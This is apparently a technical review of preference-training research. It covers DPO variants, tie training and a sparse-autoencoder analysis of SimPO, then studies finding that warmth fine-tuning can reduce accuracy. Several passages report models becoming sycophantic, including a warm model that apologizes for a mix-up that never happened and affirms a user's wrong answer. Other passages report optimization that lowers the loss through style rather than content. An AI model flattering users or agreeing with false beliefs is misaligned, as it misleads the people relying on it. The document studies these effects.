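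The figure of two thirds depends on the judge, GPT-5-mini, whose scores no human checked. It was given the article and scored each rejected response from 0 to 1 for accuracy, and a score below 0.5 counted as wrong. Scores were also lowered for responses that used less of the article's wording than the chosen response did, so some of the "wrong" responses were probably just vague. When GPT-5-mini compared the two answers without the article, only about 11% of the rejected responses to multiple-choice questions counted as wrong, instead of 33%.

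### What the first training step teaches

All pairs start with the same weight, so the first DPO step pushes down every rejected response equally hard, whether it is right or wrong. For the question about Charlie, as for the dough pair, the effects on the shared fact partly cancel, but the difference in style remains. That difference was large, with rejected responses averaging 135 words against 61 for chosen ones when the prompt listed options, and 254 against 73 when it didn't.

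The cancellation is not exact, though. The rejected response is the answer the model gives by default, so training suppresses the model's usual way of stating the fact and promotes a wording it seldom uses. Yamamoto and Kawahara describe the result as pushing down knowledge the model has just acquired.

They write the margin of pair $i$ as $m_i\approx m_i^{F}+m^{S}$, a part due to facts plus a part due to style. The style part has no index because they assume it is the same for every pair, since all chosen responses follow one template and all rejected ones come from one model. If a share $p$ of the pairs has a factual difference, the first step moves the model in the direction

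$$p\,\overline{\nabla_\theta m^{F}}+\nabla_\theta m^{S}$$

where the bar is an average over the pairs with a factual difference. With $p$ at one third, the factual part has a third of its full strength and the style part has all of it.

Style can also interfere with learning facts later in training, because a model can achieve a low loss on every pair through style alone. Once style has raised the scaled margin $\beta m$ to 3, a pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.05, whether or not the model has learned the fact in it.

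*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) proves a more general result for a simplified model that scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. The first DPO step changes the weights in proportion to the average difference in features between chosen and rejected responses, so the model immediately starts to learn any attribute that is more common among chosen responses, whether or not it is relevant.

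Whether the model keeps that weight depends on how style and content vary together. As long as margins stay small, training settles where $\Sigma\tilde\theta=\tfrac{2}{\beta}\mu$. Here $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights since training began, and $\Sigma$ holds the average products of the feature differences. Take one content feature $c$ and one style feature $s$, scale both differences to a mean square of 1, and let $r$ be their average product. The style weight is then

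$$\tilde\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s-r\mu_c}{1-r^2}$$

If $r$ is zero, the style weight is proportional to the average style difference $\mu_s$. If $\mu_s$ is zero but $r$ is not, style still gets some weight, an effect that Moya and colleagues call correlation leakage. The style weight is zero when $\mu_s=r\mu_c$, for example when chosen responses are longer only because better answers need more words. In that case, early training steps put weight on length and later steps remove it. Collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't help, because $\mu$ and $r$ stay the same.

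### A weight that cancels the style

Yamamoto and Kawahara remove the style part by reversing the style-only pairs. Their loss, style-debiased DPO, treats a pair with a factual difference just as DPO does. On a style-only pair it swaps the two responses, so the model's own correct answer becomes the preferred one, and multiplies the loss by a weight $w$:

$$\mathcal L_i=c_i\big[-\log\sigma(\beta m_i)\big]+(1-c_i)\,w\,\big[-\log\sigma(-\beta m_i)\big]$$

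The indicator $c_i$ is 1 if the rejected response is factually wrong and 0 otherwise. Among $N$ pairs, $Np$ pull the model towards the style of the chosen responses, and $N(1-p)$ push it away with strength $w$. The two balance when

$$Np-wN(1-p)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The weight follows from the data and needs no tuning. On QuALITY it is about 0.5.

In the paper's illustration, each of five pairs contributes one unit of style, and two of them also contribute one unit of fact each. DPO adds these up to five units of style and two of fact. With style-debiased DPO, $p$ is 2/5 and $w$ is 2/3, so the style comes to $2-3\times\tfrac23=0$ and both units of fact remain. Simply deleting the three style-only pairs would leave two units of style alongside the two of fact.

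This balance is guaranteed only at the first step, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. It isn't quite the same here, because the rejected responses vary widely in length.

Reversal also has the side effect of making the reference answers in the style-only pairs less likely. Those answers all end with a line such as "Answer: C." followed by the end-of-reply marker. In early runs, the marker became so unlikely that the model repeated one sentence up to the length limit. Yamamoto and Kawahara now leave the marker out of the log-probabilities and add a penalty when a correct rejected response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

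### Results on QuALITY

The runs in this table share the same data, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and one random seed. About half of the training examples were general preference pairs, which help preserve other abilities. Accuracy counts only replies in the required format. For the objectives, the length and format values are from the final checkpoint unless the table gives two values.

| Objective | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Mean words per reply | Replies in valid format |
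|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 56.21% | 56.21% | 28 | 95.4% |
| DPO | 56.01% | 54.64% | 15 | 97.1% |
| IPO | 55.68% | 45.98% | 19 | 54.8% |
| KTO | 56.05% | 54.47% | 2 | 100% |
| SamPO | 57.32% | 57.32% | 2 | 99.6% |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.17% | 57.98% | 200 at best, 382 at the end | 93.1% at best, 93.4% at the end |

The learning rate mattered about as much as the loss. At $10^{-6}$, the rate from the original DPO work, DPO fell from a peak of 52.77% to 47.01%, and more than a third of its final replies were in an invalid format. Style-debiased DPO also fell, from 56.61% to 50.56%. At $2.5\times10^{-7}$, results were fairly stable under both losses. DPO went from 56.53% to 56.27% and the debiased loss from 58.01% to 57.22%. Large updates therefore damage the model under either loss. The debiased loss had the higher peak at each of the three rates, by 1.5 to 3.8 points.

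Most of the smaller differences in accuracy are within the variation between seeds. Yamamoto and Kawahara repeated only style-debiased DPO with other seeds. Its best accuracies were 59.17%, 59.91% and 56.57%, with a mean of 58.55% and a standard deviation of 1.75 points. Given that spread, the peak accuracies of DPO, IPO and KTO are indistinguishable from the baseline, and so is SamPO's, which is 1.11 points higher than the baseline. Style-debiased DPO's lead of 1.85 points over SamPO is about one standard deviation.

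All three debiased runs beat the baseline at their best checkpoints, so some improvement is likely. But their final checkpoints averaged 56.83%, only 0.6 points above the baseline, and one of the three ended below it. Yamamoto and Kawahara don't describe a separate validation set for picking checkpoints, and picking them on the test questions slightly inflates every method's score. The largest differences from the baseline were negative. IPO ended ten points below it, and DPO at the higher learning rate ended nine points below.

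To isolate the effect of reversal, the paper compares the 59.17% with 55.82% from a run that left out the style-only pairs. That run used the higher learning rate, at which the full method reached only 56.61%, so most of the gap may come from the learning rate. Ordinary DPO on the same filtered pairs at $5\times10^{-7}$ is a fairer comparison, and it peaked at 56.13%, again three points below the debiased loss. Each of these two results comes from one seed.

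The reply lengths cast doubt on whether style cancelled out. If it had, the debiased model's replies should have stayed close to the baseline's 28 words. They grew to 200, toward the length of the long rejected responses, and the model began recalling the story before choosing an option. One question asks why a character named Baxter couldn't use his own bathroom. The baseline and DPO models picked a wrong option without explanation, while the debiased model retold the story and chose the right one. It reliably answered 443 questions that both other models got wrong, while the reverse was true of 303. When it is wrong, it usually tells a coherent but false version of the story just as confidently. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to reason in writing before answering, which is itself a change in style.

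SamPO, which counts the same number of tokens from both responses, went to the other extreme and replied with just "Answer:" and a letter. KTO's replies were as short, but its final accuracy was almost three points lower, so brevity probably doesn't explain SamPO's score. SamPO's replies are enough for someone who needs only the letter, but they have lost nearly everything that would help someone understand why that answer is right.

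Counting invalid replies as wrong would also change the ranking. If format failures are spread evenly over the questions, multiplying accuracy by the share of valid replies gives about 57% for SamPO, 55% for style-debiased DPO at its best, and 54% for the baseline. A developer who can't resample a malformed reply might reasonably prefer SamPO.

General ability hardly changed in the preference stage. The average score on six standard benchmarks fell 0.8 points under style-debiased DPO, after falling 6.3 points during continued pretraining.

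### Facts that change over time

The evidence for the debiased loss is stronger on AToKE, a benchmark of facts with dates. For example, the footballer Brian Kidd played for Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and for Arsenal from 1974 to 1976, so the right answer depends on the period. Yamamoto and Kawahara stored the old and new fact for 8,819 such cases, then trained on pairs built in the same way as before. The set for their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, contained 387,287 pairs, and 85.2% of them differed only in style.

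| Model | Rejected responses that were wrong | Accuracy before preference training | After DPO | After style-debiased DPO | Mean words (before, DPO, debiased) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8% | 0.885 | 0.738 | 0.982 | 6, 40, 272 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 0.844 | 0.485 | 0.890 | 7, 3, 33 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 73.4% | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.916 | 10, 3, 10 |

In Llama, DPO lowered accuracy on the new facts from 0.892 to 0.620, but on the old facts only from 0.878 to 0.855. Across the three models, DPO did the most harm where nearly all rejected responses were right and very little in Gemma, where most were wrong. One would expect this order if the harm comes from training against correct answers. Each figure comes from a single seed, but most of the gaps are many times larger than the seed variation on QuALITY.

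Length is less of a problem for interpreting these results. GPT-5-mini accepted any reply that contained the right answer and didn't contradict it, which could favor long replies. The debiased Llama's median reply had 10 words, though 18% of its replies ran past 1,000 words, mostly by repeating a sentence or two. Gemma's accuracy rose by 0.23 with no change in mean length, which is the best evidence that the debiased loss does more than lengthen replies.

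The debiased loss doesn't stop facts from interfering with one another. With this loss, Qwen3's accuracy on new facts with an explicit date fell from 0.901 to 0.870. About 72% of the newly wrong replies gave the answer to a different case.

### Which features lower the SimPO loss

We can also find out what a preference loss rewards by examining the model's internal activations. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) did this for SimPO with two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it. It used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that express a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Many of these features match a recognizable concept, such as code syntax or flattery.

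Ferrao and colleagues froze each model and trained a small adapter to strengthen or weaken features at one layer, using the SimPO loss on UltraFeedback. A language model then used the features' text descriptions to identify style features, such as punctuation, lists and markup, and alignment features, such as honesty, ethics and safety. Finally, the researchers switched off the adapter's changes to one group at a time and measured the loss.

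| Condition | SimPO loss, 2B model | SimPO loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both switched off | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Ferrao and colleagues conclude that preference optimization works by exploiting style, which their results support well for the 2B model but only partly for the 9B model. In the 2B model, switching off the style features undid 58% of the improvement in the loss, while switching off the alignment features undid 1%. In the 9B model, the figures were 21% and 6%, and more than half of the improvement remained with both groups off. When they retrained the 9B adapter without access to style features, the loss was only slightly worse, at 2.62 compared with 2.46.

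The feature labels are a weak point, particularly in the 9B model. To check them, one author labeled 300 features per category by hand. In the 9B sample, the automatic labels missed 44 of the 67 features the author considered stylistic, so the 21% is probably too low. The categories also don't match the distinction between style and substantive content. Neither category is meant to contain features for facts or topics, and features for mathematical notation and code comments are among those the 2B adapter strengthened most.

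More seriously, the adapter badly damaged the models. Accuracy on grade-school math fell from 53% to 7% in the 2B model and from 76% to zero in the 9B model. The 9B model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and sample replies from the 2B model ran words together without spaces. Yet the 9B adapter reached a lower preference loss than a published SimPO fine-tune of the same model that had kept its math ability. Li and colleagues also saw good ranking alongside bad writing. The feature analysis is therefore good evidence of what can lower the SimPO loss, but much weaker evidence of what a usable SimPO model has learned.

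### Adding pairs of equal quality

Moya and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the DPO loss as it is. They add pairs whose responses are equally good but differ in some irrelevant attribute, and pick the winner of each by a coin flip. They call these pairs ties, and a style-only pair is one kind of tie. Averaged over both possible labels, the loss on a tie with scaled margin $z=\beta m$ is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(z)+\log\sigma(-z)\big]$$

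This is smallest at $z=0$, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.13 when $z$ is 2 or −2. Training on a tie therefore penalizes the model for preferring either of two equally good answers.

Because of the random labels, ties add nothing to the average style difference. Training still begins by learning style from the ordinary pairs, but the style weight settles at a lower value. In the simplest case, with style and content uncorrelated, the ties multiply it by

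$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs, and $\lambda_0$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean squared style differences in the ordinary pairs and the ties. If ties make up 30% of the data and $\sigma^2$ equals $\lambda_0$, the style weight falls to 70% of its former value. If $\sigma^2$ is instead five times $\lambda_0$, the weight falls to 32%.

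The reversed pairs in style-debiased DPO are also ties, but their labels are chosen to cancel the style difference instead of at random. Random labels can't remove the bias completely, but they don't require every pair to have the same style difference. Yamamoto and Kawahara did not test random labels on their own data, though that would have been the natural comparison.

The main language-model test of tie training used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to choose the better of two invented hotels. Quality depended on things like price, distance and star rating. Building age, lobby size and the number of employees did not affect quality, but in the training data they almost always favored the better hotel.

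| Test condition | DPO | DPO with 30% ties |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant details favor the better hotel | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Irrelevant details are unrelated to quality | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Irrelevant details favor the worse hotel | 64.2% | 86.7% |

In a separate sweep over five seeds, making half of the data ties raised accuracy in the last condition by 22.3 points, and the first 10% of ties accounted for 11.4 of those points. Adding more ordinary pairs is a poor substitute for adding ties. In an experiment with a small neural network, accuracy under a reversed pattern stayed near 25% as the number of pairs grew to 128,000, but reached about 70% when a quarter of the pairs were ties.

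### Choosing which ties to add

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* that a model learns much more from some ties than from others. The gradient from a tie is proportional to $\tanh(z/2)$, where $z$ is the model's margin between the two responses, so a model that is already indifferent between them learns nothing from the tie. The researchers first train a model with DPO on the ordinary pairs alone, then use it to compute the margin of every candidate tie and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. Finally, they train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and these ties.

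One of their tasks involves style in the everyday sense. Each pair had a safe and an unsafe response, and the safe one was always preferred. They inserted blue diamond emojis so that the safe response usually had more of them, and created ties by stripping the emojis from safe responses. When they reversed the emoji pattern at test time, a model trained with 500 selected ties ranked 68.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 59.3% for a model trained with 500 random ties. On a new version of the hotel task, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%.

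Using all 2,000 emoji ties raised accuracy under the reversed pattern to 75.5%. Accuracy under the original pattern fell from 96.1% to 92.6%, because the emojis had been a useful clue there. The ties worked best as part of the main training run. When the researchers instead added them in further training of the DPO model, accuracy under the reversed pattern reached only 66.8%, and the model's margins became slightly more sensitive to emojis.

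These accuracies come from the implicit reward on stored answers. They don't show whether the model would use fewer emojis in its own writing.

Tied pairs can also hurt performance. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that adding them to ordinary DPO made translation and summarization worse. They avoided the drop with two variants of the loss that give a tie its own probability. The drop may occur because two equally good translations often differ in more than style, so training the model to prefer one can make good content in the other less likely.

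Tie training also assumes that someone can tell when two answers are equally good. In the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the method, one commenter objected that developers can't observe quality itself, only more or less careful judgments of it. The reply accepted this, saying that ties can reduce the influence of attributes that sway a hasty judge but can't take a model beyond the most careful judgment available. The same limit applies to style-debiased DPO. On QuALITY, giving the judge the source article tripled the share of rejected answers it marked wrong, and each changed verdict reverses the direction in which the loss trains on that pair.

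## Training models to sound warm

SFT on rewritten replies uses no rejected responses, so it never trains against a correct answer as DPO did on QuALITY, but it can still make a model less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) fine-tuned five models on chatbot replies rewritten in a warmer tone and found that all five made more factual errors. The final version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), appeared in *Nature* with a wider set of controls. Other researchers have since disputed that warmth caused the errors.

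### Five models trained on warmer replies

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats that people had with ChatGPT. They drew equal numbers of conversations from six categories, which included factual questions, technical help, advice and refusals. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound like a close and supportive friend. They instructed it to express empathy, say "we" and validate the user's feelings, while keeping every fact and adding little length. The researchers checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals.

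They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o for up to ten passes through this data. An automatic measure of warmth rose steeply in the first two passes and then leveled off, so they tested each model after the second pass. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer than the originals.

The tests used 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that the researchers reworded as questions about a relative. Another 125 prompts invited the models to endorse conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models wrote free-form answers, which GPT-4o graded.

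Error rates before training ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. Warmth training raised them by an average of 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, but none of these averages reaches 10, so that range probably describes particular models on harder versions of the questions. In those versions, the user also mentioned a feeling, a relationship with the model or the stakes, or stated a wrong answer as a belief.

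| What the user added to the question | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

For the last two rows, the baseline with nothing added is 6.8 rather than 7.4. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference on their own.

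Warm models could also be too agreeable when the user had claimed nothing. In one example from the 2025 version, the user asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. The warm Mistral-Small apologized for an earlier mix-up that had not happened, told the user they were absolutely right, and named John Swinney. The correct answer was Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded.

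The rewritten replies were meant to keep the original facts, so the models probably didn't learn these errors directly from the data. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language and reluctance to contradict people occur together in human writing, so that training a model to produce one brings out the other. If so, the link between style and accuracy should be visible before any warmth training. They tested something close to this by asking three of the original models for warmth in a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. Accuracy often fell again, though the drops were smaller and less consistent. When the question contained a wrong belief, accuracy fell by as much as 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama-70B.

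### What training towards a colder tone rules out

Warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K's grade-school math, which suggests that general damage from fine-tuning doesn't explain their errors. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm models also refused the harmful requests in AdvBench about as often as the originals. However, Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training makes models easier to talk into harmful output. To test whether the training data were responsible, they rewrote the user's messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies.

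Length explains little of the increase in errors. Warm answers averaged 734 characters and the originals 877, but adjusting for this reduced the average increase only from 7.4 points to 7.0. However, the adjustment uses total length, which includes any expressions of sympathy. If 150 of a warm answer's 734 characters offer sympathy, only 584 are left to answer the question.

In the most informative control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with cold replies, which were concise, direct and free of reassurance. Changes in error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore doesn't have to lower accuracy, at least in these three models.

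This control doesn't show how much of the gap comes from warmth, because a cold style may itself improve accuracy. Suppose that fine-tuning on any version of the conversations lowers accuracy by 5 points, and that learning to answer directly raises it by 5. The cold model would then match the original, and the loss from fine-tuning would be wrongly attributed to warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. They also had to use a lower learning rate for GPT-4o's cold run, which was less stable, so that comparison is less well controlled than the other two.

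### The same corpus with no change of tone

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added a control, training on the original replies, to separate the two effects. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions. The no-tone version keeps ChatGPT's replies unchanged. The warm version rewrites all of them with the earlier study's warmth instructions. The adaptive version fits the tone to the request: direct for facts, math and code, firm for users who are mistaken, professional for medical, legal and safety matters, and warm for emotional support.

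They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters for one pass through each version. The table gives the change in score from the untrained model, in the order no-tone, warm, adaptive.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.14, +0.02, −0.09 | +0.01, −0.03, +0.08 | −0.27, −0.23, −0.17 |
| MASK | −0.16, −0.08, +0.20 | +0.32, +0.34, +0.37 | −0.26, −0.11, +0.04 |
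| TruthfulQA | −0.09, −0.09, −0.06 | −0.09, −0.06, −0.07 | −0.03, −0.02, −0.02 |
| TriviaQA | −0.02, −0.06, −0.07 | −0.05, −0.09, −0.05 | −0.14, −0.05, −0.12 |
| MedQA | −0.02, −0.03, +0.02 | −0.03, −0.04, −0.05 | −0.10, −0.09, −0.10 |
| CounselBench | −0.22, +0.81, −0.11 | −0.91, +0.05, −0.79 | −0.36, +0.94, −0.23 |

MASK tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the belief it states when asked neutrally. For CounselBench, GPT-4o rates the empathy in replies to mental-health questions from 1 to 5. The other scores are shares of correct answers.

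No-tone training lowered Llama's score by 0.14 on GSM8K and 0.16 on MASK. Warm training on the same conversations left its GSM8K score about the same and lowered its MASK score by half as much. DeepSeek-R1 did worse after no-tone training than after warm training on every test in the table. The best evidence here that warmth reduces performance is from TriviaQA, where the warm versions of Llama and Qwen3 scored 0.04 below the no-tone versions. With 500 questions, that difference is only slightly more than one standard error.

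Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is distribution shift, not warmth. The training data are long chats, while the tests are mostly single questions about facts and reasoning. Their results support this for their own models, but the three versions of the data may differ in more than tone. The no-tone replies are old ChatGPT output, whereas a model rewrote the replies in the other two versions and may have improved them in other ways. Rewriting the no-tone replies without changing their tone would have made a better control.

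The conclusion is harder to extend to the earlier experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, where GSM8K scores barely changed. Shi and colleagues trained their models on about five times as many conversations, at twice the learning rate, so the corpus could do more damage. They also used different tests, including multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA. Ibrahim and colleagues had also found little change on MMLU, which is multiple choice. The sycophancy test that Shi and colleagues used asks for opinions on politics and philosophy, so it doesn't show whether a warm model will endorse a false statement of fact.

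No model was tested with both controls. The cold runs used GPT-4o and two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, while the no-tone runs used only small models, which fine-tuning may damage more easily. The no-tone control shows that a drop in accuracy after warm SFT is not, by itself, evidence against warmth. The cold control makes it unlikely that the conversations alone caused the errors in the larger models. Both conclusions can hold. A no-tone run of the original five models on open-ended questions with wrong beliefs would settle whether warmth caused the errors.

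### Where uniform warmth cost more than adaptive tone

In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues tried to remove the mismatch between training and testing. They collected 4,803 prompts from ten sources that matched the abilities they tested. About 40% called for a direct tone, 29% for a professional one, 17% for warmth and 15% for firmness. GPT-4o answered every prompt twice, once with the warmth instructions and once in the tone that suited the source.

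Most of the losses shrank or disappeared. The GSM8K score fell by 0.01 in the warm Llama and not at all in the warm DeepSeek-R1. This fits the distribution-shift account, but the new training set was also less than a third the size of the old one. It also included 900 training problems from GSM8K, so the models had practiced some of the tasks they were tested on.

Tone still mattered on MASK. Adaptive tone scored higher than uniform warmth in all six comparisons.

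| Model | Before training | ShareGPT, warm | ShareGPT, adaptive | Task-aligned, warm | Task-aligned, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

MASK has only 125 prompts here, so a single gap of less than about 0.12 could be chance, but four of the six gaps are larger. Uniform warmth also left all three models less honest than before training when the data was task-aligned. Both versions use the same prompts, so the corpus can't explain the gap between them, and "warmth is not the root cause" is too strong as a general claim.

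Adaptive tone changes content as well as style. GPT-4o wrote new answers for the task-aligned set, and a firm answer to a mistaken user corrects the mistake, so part of the benefit probably came from examples of disagreement. Llama chose an answer other than the one the user favored in 3.7% of opinion questions both before training and after warm training, and in 9.6% after adaptive training. This is a clear improvement, but the model still agreed with the user about 90% of the time.

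Adaptive tone did not help with factual knowledge. On TruthfulQA and MedQA, the warm task-aligned models matched or beat the adaptive ones in all three families.

### Adding emotion to factual questions

Shi and colleagues built EMOFACT to test the earlier finding that sadness makes warm models worse. It adds a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each of 1,664 questions from ten benchmarks, producing 13,312 altered versions. They used it to test Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and the task-aligned versions of both.

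Sadness in users' messages did not widen the accuracy gap between warm and original models much. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell by 0.04 for the original Llama and 0.05 for the warm one. In medical reasoning, the original fell much further, from 0.43 to 0.29, while the warm model fell from 0.53 to 0.49. The original sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. These warm models had lost little accuracy in training, so they are a weak test of whether sadness worsens an existing drop in accuracy.

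MASK scores rose with emotion in all six models. Shi and colleagues interpret this as the models responding more carefully and honestly, but some of the rise may come from evasion. In the original Llama, an emotional sentence after the question raised MASK by 0.24 and cut medical accuracy by 0.26, while one before the question changed each by only 0.01. A model that responds to the user's distress instead of the request leaves a medical question unanswered. It also doesn't write a requested article claiming that the moon landing was a hoax, so it avoids contradicting itself.

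### Rewarding empathy with GRPO

Shi and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning. For each of 3,000 prompts in which someone describes an emotional situation, the model wrote a short analysis of the user's feelings and then a reply. It sampled eight completions per prompt, and a judge model with 9 billion parameters scored them. The reward was

$$r=\frac{3}{1/e_1+1/e_2+1/e_3}+0.5\,b-0.001\,\max(0,\,|y|-768)$$

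The normalized score $e_1$ measures how well the analysis captures the user's point of view, $e_2$ how warmly the reply is phrased, and $e_3$ whether it meets the need behind the message. The first term is their harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one score is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.54, so warm phrasing can't fully make up for misreading the user. The judge's rating $b$ covers effectiveness, clarity, efficiency, objectivity and accuracy. The last term penalizes every token beyond 768.

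After 500 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.01, the CounselBench rating had risen from 3.59 to 3.92. TriviaQA had fallen from 0.35 to 0.29, a drop of about 30 of 500 questions, or roughly two standard errors. MASK had fallen from 0.26 to 0.20, a drop of seven or eight prompts that could easily be chance. GSM8K stayed at 0.87 and MedQA rose slightly.

The reward included accuracy, but the judge had no reference answers and a prompt about a bereavement rarely tests factual knowledge, so this training would not have penalized the model for forgetting trivia. The experiment also had no control like the no-tone run or the penalty-free run in the GRPO experiment on length, so the loss could come from the empathy reward or from 500 steps of training on emotional conversations.

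### Comfort in place of advice, before and after DPO

None of these experiments compares objectives. Ariel and Laban (2026) come closer in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* by testing one model at successive stages of training. They study goal displacement, in which a reply offers reassurance instead of the help the user asked for. For example, a user who has just lost their job and has two months of savings might ask what to do first. A useful reply may acknowledge the fear, but it also tells them to file for unemployment and work out their monthly spending. A reply that shows goal displacement tells them to take their time and lean on friends.

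To measure displacement, raters mentally delete every purely supportive sentence and judge whether the rest is still a complete answer. They score it from 0 to 3, and 2 or more counts as a failure. A kind reply passes as long as it also helps. The benchmark has 230 invented scenarios of four types, depending on whether a hard fact stands in the way of the user's plan and whether the user is in distress.

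Among 18 models, the failure rate on scenarios with such a fact ranged from 37.7% for Llama 3 8B to zero for several newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To find out where in training the failures disappear, Ariel and Laban used OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from after pretraining, after SFT and after DPO.

| Scenario | What counts as failure | Pretrained | After SFT | After DPO |
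|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard fact, no distress | Encourages an unworkable plan | 9.2% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Hard fact and distress | Comforts but doesn't help | 52.3% | 52.3% | 13.8% |
| Distress, user wants only empathy | Offers unrequested solutions | 91.4% | 31.4% | 34.3% |
| Neither | Gives reassurance, not an answer | 13.8% | 13.8% | 0% |

For distressed users who needed practical help, SFT did not change the failure rate, but it fell by 38.5 percentage points after DPO. Two language models scored the replies. The authors also scored a small sample of 25 replies from each checkpoint and found the same pattern, with failure rates of 24% before SFT, 32% after SFT and 4% after DPO.

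The improvement may not be due to the DPO objective, because the DPO stage also introduced new prompts and answers. If the chosen responses in the preference data were more practical than the SFT demonstrations, more SFT on those responses might have produced much of the same improvement. DPO also started from the SFT model, so the result doesn't show whether DPO could replace SFT.

General improvement also explains part of the drop. In the scenarios with neither distress nor an obstacle, failures fell from 13.8% to zero. Ariel and Laban attribute the earlier failures to incoherent output from the less finished checkpoints. If incoherence was equally common in the distress scenarios, it accounts for about 14 points of the 38.5-point drop.

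DPO also did not train the model to recognize what a user wants. When people asked only to be listened to, it offered solutions in about a third of cases, as it had after SFT. The preference data may have favored practical content in general, which can help after a job loss, for example, even when the user only wants to vent and such content is no help.

### DPO and SFT on the same chosen answers

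One experiment in a related area does hold the data fixed. In *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to reframe how people explain bad events. For example, someone who didn't get a raise may blame a lack of talent, which is personal and permanent. The reframed explanation might be this year's budget. Cognitive therapy uses this kind of reframing because habitual self-blame raises the risk of depression.

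An evaluator model rated each reframed text from 1 to 5 on four qualities: attributional shift (how far the explanation moves towards outside, temporary and specific causes), constructive coping (whether the text contains a useful way of dealing with the problem), freedom from catastrophizing, and coherence (logical structure and a clear focus). To build preference pairs, Zhou and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the ones with the highest and lowest average ratings if they differed by at least 0.5. They also removed near-duplicates, which eliminated some of the pairs most likely to cause likelihood displacement in DPO.

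They then trained DeepSeek-R1-8B with DPO on the pairs, and separately with SFT on the chosen answers alone.

| Rating (1–5, higher is better) | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributional shift | 4.15 | 4.23 | 4.65 |
| Freedom from catastrophizing | 3.90 | 4.02 | 4.22 |
| Constructive coping | 3.51 | 3.66 | 4.21 |
| Coherence | 4.73 | 4.54 | 4.82 |

DPO improved the three target qualities roughly three to six times as much as SFT did, and it preserved coherence, which SFT lowered. OLMo-2 lacks this comparison. Both runs used the same chosen answers, so the advantage comes from the rejected answers and the loss that uses them. Checks that did not rely on the rating scheme also favored DPO. Words such as "always" and "never", which are more common in depressive thinking, became about half as frequent. A human expert preferred the DPO output in 84 of 100 blind comparisons.

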